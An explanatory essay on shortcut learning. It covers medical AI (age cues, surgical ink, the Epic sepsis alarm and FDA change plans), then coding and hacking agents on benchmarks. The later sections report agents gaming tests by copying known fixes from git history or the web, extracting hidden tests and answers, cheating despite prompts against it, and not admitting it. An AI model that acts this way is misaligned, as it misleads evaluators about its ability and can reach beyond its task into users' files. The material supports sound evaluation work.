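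Age and sex can be real risk factors. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, mostly at Google, therefore did not treat every use of them as a shortcut. They called it one if it made the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their test works as follows:

1. Train a model to detect a disease, with a second output that predicts the patient's age.
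2. Repeat this many times, sometimes rewarding the model for storing information about age and sometimes penalising it.
3. Measure how much age information each version contains, by trying to predict age from its internal state.
4. Measure how much each version's error rates vary with age, and check whether the versions with more age information are less fair.

Researchers trained 125 versions of a model that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH data. Patients with an effusion were only about three years older on average than those without, and the correlation between age information and unfairness was weak but statistically significant, at 0.22. When the researchers dropped training images to widen the age difference to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation disappeared, which removed the shortcut without lowering the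 AUC (0.883, compared with 0.882 on the original data).

Knowing that a model contains information about age is not enough to tell whether it uses age as a shortcut. Some versions trained on the balanced data could predict age about as well as some trained on the age-skewed data. But their performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age after balanced training and 47% per decade after skewed training.

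In the data for a skin-disease model, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model was much less likely to recognise acne in older people. But the correlation between age information and unfairness was 0.18 and not statistically significant, so Brown and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients. That correlation is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. Users of the method also have to decide what counts as a considerable improvement, so it can inform a judgement about legitimacy but not replace one.

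A cue may also be acceptable at one hospital and harmful at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They used ordinary training, group DRO and other methods that reduce reliance on age, sex or race. They then measured the fairness gap, the difference between groups in how often a model misses disease. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The corrections could close this gap at the original hospital with little loss of AUC, but some of the fairer models did worse on other measures, such as how well their probabilities matched actual disease rates.

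The researchers then tested the models on five other X-ray datasets. A model with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they examined, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weakly positive.

A developer who picks the model that is fairest at its own hospital may therefore pick the wrong one for new sites. Yang and colleagues found that, among models with good overall performance, choosing the one with the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at new sites. Brown and colleagues found such information to be a poor guide to fairness, but they were comparing models trained on differently balanced data, whereas Yang and colleagues were choosing among models trained on the same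 data. Within a single dataset, both teams found cases where models with more demographic information were less fair.

Yang and colleagues argue that a model should sometimes use demographic information. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so they think a model should rely on it as much as its true effect warrants. Race may be related to a disease only through poverty or access to care, which vary between places. They would let whoever deploys the model decide whether it may use race as a stand-in for these factors.

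### Answering medical questions without the image

Newer medical models can answer written questions about an image, which brings back the problem of guessing from the text. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without the images, most of the models still scored well above the 20% expected from random guessing. They may have memorised the questions or learned which diagnoses are common. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when the image is missing, but the scoring counts it as a mistake.

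*NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark about brain scans, cites a finding by Asadi and colleagues that leading models keep 70 to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions without the images. This measure can exaggerate the problem, because a model that scores 50% with the images and 25% by guessing among four options without them would still keep half of its accuracy.

Comparing the score without images with the score from guessing is more informative. On MedBookVQA, a benchmark based on medical textbooks, the score was 49.2% without images and 25% from guessing. Before releasing NeuroQA, its maintainers tried to narrow this gap. They removed questions with very predictable answers, made "yes" and "no" equally common, spread the correct options evenly over the answer positions, and deleted wording that revealed which dataset a scan came from. A model without the scans still got 49.4%, about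 10 points more than guessing. Clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, so even matching their score would be weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited six sets of medical image questions and built a repaired subset of 1,000. Models scored 5.21% on this subset when given only the text and 12.33% when given only the answer options. Both scores are below chance for questions with four or five options. The subset may favour questions where the textual clues point to a wrong answer, like the hard part of SNLI, or the models may have refused to answer some questions.

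Removing the image also can't reveal a shortcut inside it, so Wang and colleagues checked the images for visible text, medical devices and added marks. These are the same kinds of cues that had misled the chest X-ray models.

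## Two clinical products: a skin-lesion classifier and a sepsis alarm

These chest X-ray models were mostly research projects, but researchers have found similar shortcuts in two products that doctors were using. One scores moles for their resemblance to skin cancer, and the other warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both models responded to signs that a doctor was already suspicious. The maker of the skin-cancer product told users to keep such signs out of the picture, while the maker of the sepsis alarm rebuilt its model.

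### Surgical ink and scale bars

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how this ink affects Moleanalyzer pro, a neural network that the German company FotoFinder sells in Europe as a medical device. They took close-up pictures of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then made a third set by manually cropping the ink out of the marked pictures. Since all three sets show the same lesions, differences between patients cannot explain the results.

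| Pictures | Melanomas flagged (sensitivity) | Harmless moles cleared (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 (100%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 (100%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink had been more common on the melanomas in the training pictures and that the network had therefore learned to associate ink with melanoma.

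A test set with the same pattern would hide the problem. If only the melanomas had ink, the network would flag all 23 and clear 90 of the 107 harmless moles. If only the harmless moles had ink, it would flag 22 of the melanomas and clear only 49 of the moles.

Cropping out the ink produced fewer false alarms (3) than using pictures without ink (17), probably because cropping also removed other distractions or made the lesion fill more of the picture. Blocking this shortcut therefore did not lower accuracy, but somebody had to crop every picture.

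Many pictures of moles also include a scale bar to show their size. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the harmless moles. With four of the six bars, it classified only 0% to 43.9% of them correctly.

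Only two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks melanomas above moles, whatever the cut-off for a warning. At least two of the four harmful bars therefore seem to have raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. A higher cut-off might have undone much of that damage, but different bars might have needed different cut-offs.

The first paper recommended that users avoid skin markings in images meant for a neural network, and the second recommended that they avoid scale bars unless specific measures were in place to counter their effects.

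By 2024, FotoFinder was giving users similar instructions. In the Moleanalyzer pro user manual, FotoFinder (2024) tells doctors not to use the AI score within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings (e.g. tattoos)". This seems to cover surgical ink. The manual gives no reason for the rule, so it may not be a response to the research. FotoFinder also lists requesting a score for an unsuitable picture as a foreseeable misuse, and states that the user alone bears the risk of improper use.

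The list of unsuitable pictures does not mention scale bars, and the manual describes a lens attachment that adds a scale to the picture for calibration and image analysis. FotoFinder's own scale may not distort the AI score, since two of the six bars in the 2021 test had no significant effect on specificity.

The software can also display a heatmap of the areas that most affected the score. On its *Moleanalyzer pro* product page, FotoFinder suggests using the heatmap to check whether artifacts influenced the result. The heatmap is only available in the online version, and a doctor still has to notice the problem and decide what to do about the score.

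### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. Its Epic Sepsis Model uses each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic recommended that hospitals set the alarm threshold between 5 and 8.

One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by relying on their suspicion. This is a shortcut, like the chest drain in the X-ray models, because doctors need an early warning before they have recognized the problem themselves.

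Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own figure was between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

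Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The gap between the two figures therefore does not measure the effect of the shortcut.

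Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for the shortcut more directly. They used 77,582 stays at the same medical centre between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each patient, they took the model's highest score before a cutoff time, and they repeated the analysis with three different cutoffs. The strictest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), if this came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

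| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, the same share as among all patients, so an alarm gave doctors almost no information. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, which makes the middle row a less fair test of prediction than it appears.

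The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 probably overstates how much the model relied on the doctors. Less information is available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If predicting earlier is equally hard for both models, it explains 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and the Epic model's use of the orders explains the other 0.06.

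The way they chose each patient's score may also have made the model look worse. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about 5 hours after admission, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and so probably had many more chances to score high. This could explain why the AUC fell below 0.5, the value expected from guessing. But even the comparison model did little better than guessing before doctors had acted, so the case against the alarm does not depend on the exact size of the drop.

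Epic replied that the model helps patients in practice. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a spokesperson saying that several organisations, using different workflows, had published evidence of better outcomes. One favourable study came from MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University, and Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed it in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*.

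Both sides could be right, because an alarm that goes off after a doctor has ordered a blood culture adds no new suspicion but might still speed up the antibiotics. This effect seems to vary, since Kamran and colleagues also cite a study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. A hospital that wants the alarm as a reminder should measure treatment times and outcomes, because a high AUC is not evidence that either will improve.

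### Epic's 2022 overhaul

Epic had already revised the model before Kamran and colleagues published their results, which apply only to the original version. In company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it. Epic also changed the model's variables and adopted Sepsis-3, a more common definition of when sepsis begins. An Epic spokesperson said in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database that this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model.

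The new definition does not remove the shortcut by itself. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore predict Sepsis-3 several hours ahead and still alert doctors to patients they were already treating.

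Soon after the update, EHRIntelligence wrote that the new version's benefits were still unverified. Some hospitals kept version 1 for a while, and two emergency departments used it throughout 2023.

### Who pays for each repair

**Telling users to avoid the cue** requires little of the manufacturer. It also protects the published accuracy figure, because the pictures that would lower it no longer count as proper use. Clinics can easily avoid surgical ink by photographing the mole before marking it. But a patient cannot remove a tattoo for the photograph and may have to do without a score. FotoFinder handles other limits of its network the same way. For example, it trained the network only on lighter skin and tells doctors not to use the score on patients with darker skin.

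The remaining risk falls on patients whose doctors forget the rule. In the 2019 test, ink caused false alarms for 41 more of the 107 harmless moles, and such a false alarm might lead some patients to have an unnecessary biopsy. An automatic check that blocked scoring of marked pictures would be safer than an instruction in the manual.

**Retraining without the cue** requires the manufacturer to pay for new data and testing, and may lower the headline figure. FotoFinder could add pictures of harmless moles with ink to the training data, so that ink no longer predicts melanoma. The cropping results suggest that the network could be retrained this way without losing accuracy, since it performed very well when the images showed only the lesion.

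The sepsis model is a harder case. The comparison model without doctors' orders scored 0.02 lower than Epic's on the usual test and 0.04 higher on the strict one, but its strict score was still only 0.51. If Epic had removed the orders, its model might still have been of little use before treatment. The remaining data may also reflect staff's suspicion of sepsis, because nurses may record more observations for a patient they are worried about.

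**Retraining at each hospital** moves much of the work to the customer, who has to supply the data and check the result, but there is good reason to do it because the model's performance varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that looked for the causes of this variation in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. A single published figure could not have described the model's performance at all nine.

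However, local training addresses differences between hospitals, and the shortcut exists within each one. If doctors' orders remain among the inputs, a model trained on one hospital's records may get better at recognising when that hospital's doctors suspect sepsis. Its local score would rise, but its warnings might come no earlier. Small hospitals would also find this harder to detect because they have fewer sepsis cases.

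**Changing when accuracy is measured** leaves the model unchanged but gives buyers a more useful number. Somebody has to collect the exact time of every relevant order, and the vendor has to accept a lower figure. That figure also depends on which order is used as the cut-off. The Epic model's AUC was 0.61 before the first order for fluids but 0.53 before the first blood culture, so a vendor could choose the cut-off with the higher AUC and still claim to have excluded predictions made after treatment.

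Orders are also an imperfect record of what doctors think, because doctors may suspect sepsis before ordering anything, or order a test for another reason. The new measurement doesn't help patients until a hospital acts on it by replacing the model, turning off the alarm or using it for a different purpose. A hospital should still ask for the new measurement before any other repair, because without it nobody can tell whether the other repairs worked.

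In 2026, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, Epic's revised model was competing with new products from start-ups. The original had produced so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off. The shortcut had therefore wasted hospital staff's time, even though the model's reported figures had looked good.

### How US rules treat a change to a medical model

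The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Most such devices need its permission before they go on sale. The usual route, 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device have a separate route (De Novo), as do high-risk ones (premarket approval). A manufacturer that later wants to change its device significantly generally has to make a new submission, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

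A predetermined change control plan is a way to get permission for future changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the manufacturer will retrain the model and evaluate the result
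- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the agreed methods. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan may still need a new submission. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers do not have to submit a plan.

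This makes it easier to repair a shortcut that the manufacturer expected. The maker of a skin classifier could plan from the start to retrain it on pictures with ink, hair and scale bars. But people often discover shortcuts only after a product is in use, when the original plan doesn't cover the repair. The manufacturer then has to make a new submission, and may have to explain why the old version scored higher. Warning users instead could look much more attractive, even if retraining would be better for patients.

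A badly written plan could also block a repair. Suppose a manufacturer tests its classifier on pictures where ink appears mostly with melanomas, and its plan requires every new version to match the old score on those pictures. A version that ignores the ink might fail, even though it gives fewer false alarms in the clinic. The manufacturer could avoid this by setting separate targets for pictures with and without ink. The three-part structure does not rule this out, and the manufacturer could use the assessment of benefits and risks to argue that a version with a lower overall score is safer.

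The rules therefore ease repairs that a manufacturer has planned for and tend to discourage unexpected ones. A lower score can still be acceptable, because the FDA's standard is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Unlike on a leaderboard, a product does not have to outscore its rivals. A company may still worry that the lower score will hurt sales.

Interest in these plans is growing. An international forum of device regulators finalised its own principles for them in August 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). In October, the FDA listed a set of hypothetical examples for novel devices on its news page, *CDRH New* (2026).

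Neither product went through this US process in the version that the researchers tested. The skin classifier was sold under European rules, and FotoFinder's 2024 manual still shows the European CE mark. Epic released its original sepsis model without FDA review, so it could overhaul the model in 2022 without clearance for the change, but the FDA had not checked the original accuracy figures either. The evidence that those figures were misleading came from a hospital that tested the model on its own patients.

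## Coding agents that looked up the answer: which score developers published

Some coding agents have scored well on benchmarks by finding and copying a programmer's existing fix for the bug they were supposed to fix. Two developers whose models did this later published lower scores. IQuestLab replaced its original figure, while Cursor published both figures and explained why it did not trust the higher one.

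### How the fix came to be within reach

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair bugs that programmers have already reported and fixed in public software projects. For each task, the agent gets a description of the bug and a copy of the project from before the fix. After the agent edits the code, the harness runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of tasks that reviewers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-Bench Pro is a later benchmark of the same kind.

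Each of these bugs has a known fix, which is often on the public web and may also be inside the agent's copy of the project. Programmers use a system called Git to store a snapshot of each version of their code, and a maintainer sets up a task by resetting the project to an earlier snapshot. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this only changes which snapshot is current. The later ones, including the one with the fix, stay in storage until somebody deletes them. An agent that searches the project's history can therefore find the fix, which makes this a case of runtime leakage.

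In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents were looking up the answers to SWE-bench Verified problems. In one run, an agent working on an old release of the testing tool pytest noticed that later releases no longer had the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

Members of the SWE-bench team described the leak as an ordinary programming error. They had written code to remove the later history and wrongly believed it was enough. They released a corrected environment, and one of them said the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs by a tiny fraction of agents. The evidence for that was weak, because the people who reported the leak had searched only quickly and had no automatic way to check old runs. Team members also said they had read many runs without noticing the problem, and that only recent models seemed to exploit it. If so, exploitation may well have been rare in 2025,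 but it was likely to become more common as models improved.

### IQuestLab replaces its score

IQuest-Coder-V1 is a family of coding models with up to 40 billion parameters. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) presents it as an attempt to close the gap between models that anyone can download and proprietary ones like Claude Sonnet 4.5. IQuestLab first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, then corrected the score to 76.2% after rerunning the model in the repaired environment.

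A drop of 5.2 points is large for this benchmark. In November 2026, *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) listed scores for five leading models that ranged from 93.4% to 97.0%. An error the size of IQuestLab's could move a model from the bottom of that list to the top.

IQuestLab had good reasons to make the correction. The maintainers had already built the repaired environment, so the company only had to run the benchmark again. Anyone could download the model and publish the lower score. But IQuestLab could re-score only its own model, so any rival that had used the same leak and said nothing kept its advantage.

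Developers who downloaded a benchmark's environment before the maintainers repaired it keep the leak until they download the new version. Cursor still had the leak because its copies predated the repair.

### Cursor publishes two scores

Cursor makes a popular programming tool and trains its own coding model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes the company's tests of Composer 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Reward hacking means earning a reward, such as a passed test, without doing the task as intended.

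Cursor ran both models on SWE-Bench Pro in the standard harness and then in a stricter one. The stricter harness replaced the project's history with a single snapshot before the agent started and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked the internet, except for sites that supply the software packages a project needs to run. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

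| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Comparing the two Claude models in the standard harness would therefore exaggerate how much the newer one had improved at fixing bugs. OpenAI's models generally had smaller gaps too, so the leak did not help all new models equally.

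To find out what the agents were doing, Cursor had another AI agent read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs. This auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It classified each run by whether the agent had retrieved the known answer:

- In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word.
- In 9%, it found the fix in the project's stored history.

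One agent also found a web page with a copy of the benchmark's hidden tests and official answers.

Sometimes the environment gave the agent a reason to look up the answer. In a task from a related benchmark, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the version of the program installed on the test machine was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent realized that the bug had already been fixed and started searching for the fix.

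Among the runs that passed, the auditor judged that 63% had retrieved the fix. This sounds as if Opus 4.8 could honestly solve only about a third of the benchmark, but the strict harness shows otherwise. Out of 100 tasks:

- solved in the standard harness: 87.1
- of these, solved by retrieving the fix: 87.1 × 0.63 = 54.9
- solved without retrieving it: 87.1 − 54.9 = 32.2
- solved in the strict harness: 73.0

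If the model solved the same 32.2 tasks again in the strict harness, it must also have solved about 41 of the 54.9 whose answers it had previously looked up. It had apparently copied answers to many problems it could have solved, perhaps because copying was quicker. An audit can therefore show how often a model took the shortcut, but not how much the shortcut added to the score.

The strict score is not perfectly clean either. Opus 4.8 may reproduce some of the fixes from its training data, which no harness can block. The strict harness also cut off documentation and other pages that a programmer could legitimately read, so some of the drop in score may be unrelated to copying.

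Jain notes that the SWE-bench maintainers had already removed the later history from their own environments, so part of the problem came from Cursor's old copies. But that fix doesn't prevent web lookups, which were far more common than history searches in the audit. Jain also notes that the size of the gap depends on the instructions, since agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

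The audit relied on a single AI judge, but such judges seem to be good at spotting obvious cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files, and found that a language model was highly effective at detecting the unambiguous cases. Copying a fix almost word for word is fairly unambiguous, although a model that reproduces a fix from memory might produce similar code.

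Cursor had a commercial interest in discrediting public benchmarks. Jain says the company prefers tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. Private code solves the lookup problem, but outsiders cannot easily check a benchmark they cannot see, which matters more when the maintainer's own model is scored on it. However, the results Cursor published were unflattering to the company. Composer had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro of any model in the study, and its deficit to Opus 4.8 grew from 12.4 points to 19. If Cursor had only wanted to look good, it could have published nothing or only the figures for Opus.

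Publishing both scores is more informative than a correction like IQuestLab's, because the difference shows how much the model depended on the leak. Cursor still recommended that evaluators control what agents can access, read the runs, and explain the setup when they report a score.

### How to count a run that cheated

Cursor could rerun its tests with the answers blocked. An evaluator who has only the original runs must decide what to do with the runs where the agent cheated, and that choice can change the result a lot.

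METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

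| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have completed those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh, as the Cursor results suggest. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

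METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the model's other benchmark scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The range was probably the most useful thing METR published, because a single figure of 11.3 hours would have hidden how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

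In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode reported each model's pass rate and its solve rate, which excludes passes with any sign of cheating. It ran 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, where the agent has to find a secret piece of text. The average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%, so 37.1% of the passes showed signs of cheating. Some models' pass rates were as much as five times their solve rates.

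Agents cheated by searching the web for published solutions or the test's own files for the secret text. Searching for general information about a hacking technique did not count as cheating. An AI judge read every run, a program then looked for signs of cheating that the judge had missed, and the judge reconsidered any run on which the two disagreed. A person settled the remaining disagreements.

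The solve rate probably also underestimates the models' ability, because a model that looked for a published solution, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself still counts as having cheated. If the models could have honestly solved half of the puzzles they passed after cheating, the average would be 33.8% instead of 26.1%.

Even so, the audit found much more cheating than earlier ones. Kouremetis cites NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another study, which found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in models, tools and definitions could explain part of the gap. For example, Dreadnode gave every agent a web search tool. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating. Readers can't tell how much of such a score could have come from web searches.

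Evaluators cannot rely on a model to admit that it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

BrowseComp tests how well models find information online, so developers can't block the web. Anthropic investigated its own BrowseComp results for contamination and for signs that the model had detected it was being tested, then published an adjusted score. Wilson (2026) lists the investigation among the sources for *What I learned from cheating clankers*, a podcast episode on cheating in benchmarks. Adjusting the score preserves the task but corrects only for the leaks that the developer finds. The developer also judges its own model's runs, so the adjustment is more convincing if outsiders can read those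 runs.

### Is looking it up a real skill?

Some programmers who discussed the 2025 leak thought the models deserved credit for finding the answers. A good programmer checks whether somebody has already fixed a bug, and an employer would be annoyed to pay for a week's work on a problem with a published solution. Programmers who maintain software also normally copy fixes from newer versions of a program into older ones.

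This is a good argument for testing agents with the web and the project's history available, but not for using the result to measure how well they fix new bugs. The benchmark's tasks all have an answer somewhere. A company that chose Composer for its 74.7% on SWE-Bench Pro would probably be disappointed when it had a new bug in its private code, because there would be no answer to look up.

Jain accepts that some tests should let agents use everything around a real codebase, but says "the problem is when that access changes what the score means." A developer could honestly publish 74.7% as the share of bugs Composer resolves when the fix may already be public. The developer would need to show that the agent had written the fixes itself before presenting the same number as a measure of coding ability.

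Neither score exactly describes the situation of many users. A programmer with a new bug can't look up the fix but can read documentation, search for error messages and study the code's history. The strict harness removed most of these resources along with the fixes. A better test for this user would allow web access and keep the earlier history, but use bugs whose fixes are not public.

The boundary between ordinary research and cheating is harder to define. Gui considers it honest for an agent to happen upon later changes while looking through a project's history in the routine way, or for a model to remember a fix from its training data. Gui counts deliberately searching for the later fix as cheating, and searching parts of Git's storage that programmers seldom need to use as more serious cheating.

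These are reasonable rules for judging an agent's conduct, but a maintainer also has to consider the score, which a remembered fix inflates just as much as a copied one. Dreadnode's baseline instructions did not forbid web searches, so it seems unfair to accuse those agents of breaking a rule, but their pass rate is still a poor measure of hacking skill. An evaluator can reject the score without deciding whether the model did anything wrong, as NIST's approach to agent testing implies.

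### Asking the model not to cheat

The easiest fix is to forbid the shortcut in the instructions. Dreadnode tested this by running the same models on the same puzzles with two more prompts. In one, it told the models to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. In the other, it listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

The share of runs in which the agent cheated or tried to fell from 33.0% with the neutral prompt to 8.5% with the strictest one. But eight of the 22 models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and for four models an anti-cheating prompt made cheating more common. In the cheating that remained, agents relied less on web searches and more on the test's own files. An evaluator who used the prompt and stopped checking the runs would therefore publish some inflated scores.

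### Agents keep looking after the leak is closed

Closing the leak stops the agent from getting the answer, but the agent may still look for it. Gui gave nine coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times per task. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed all of the projects' later history, but nearly every model still tried to find the fix.

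The agents usually tried to solve the problem themselves first and started searching when they got stuck. After searching the project's history, some searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the software or the hidden tests. They rarely tried to look up the answer on easy problems. In Cursor's results, by contrast, Opus 4.8 copied many fixes that it could probably have written itself. Cursor's standard harness let models find the answer with a web search, so a model did not have to be stuck to look it up.

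Gui's sandbox kept the agents from doing any damage. On a programmer's own computer, the same search could reach other projects, personal files and passwords. A developer therefore has a reason to change the model even if every benchmark has a secure harness.

Gui argues that models learned this behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. For coding models, the reward usually comes from passing hidden tests. If the training environments contain the same leak as the early SWE-bench ones, a model that copies the fix earns the same reward as one that writes it, and training will make copying more likely.

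The explanation is plausible, but Gui's experiment did not test it, since it compared finished models without changing their training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides more direct evidence. It compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and finds much more cheating by the one with more reinforcement learning. Across 13 models from four developers, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning may encourage cheating, but a developer can evidently train a capable model that cheats little on a given test.

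### Training models not to cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

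| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A model's age does not explain these differences. Gray Swan published its reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the two GPT-6.2 models within a week of each other in November, and the models' cheating rates are far apart. The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can reduce cheating substantially between versions. OpenAI seems to have done the same, since METR found a lot of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol as recently as June, though METR used a different test. Gray Swan's figures do not show what either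 company changed.

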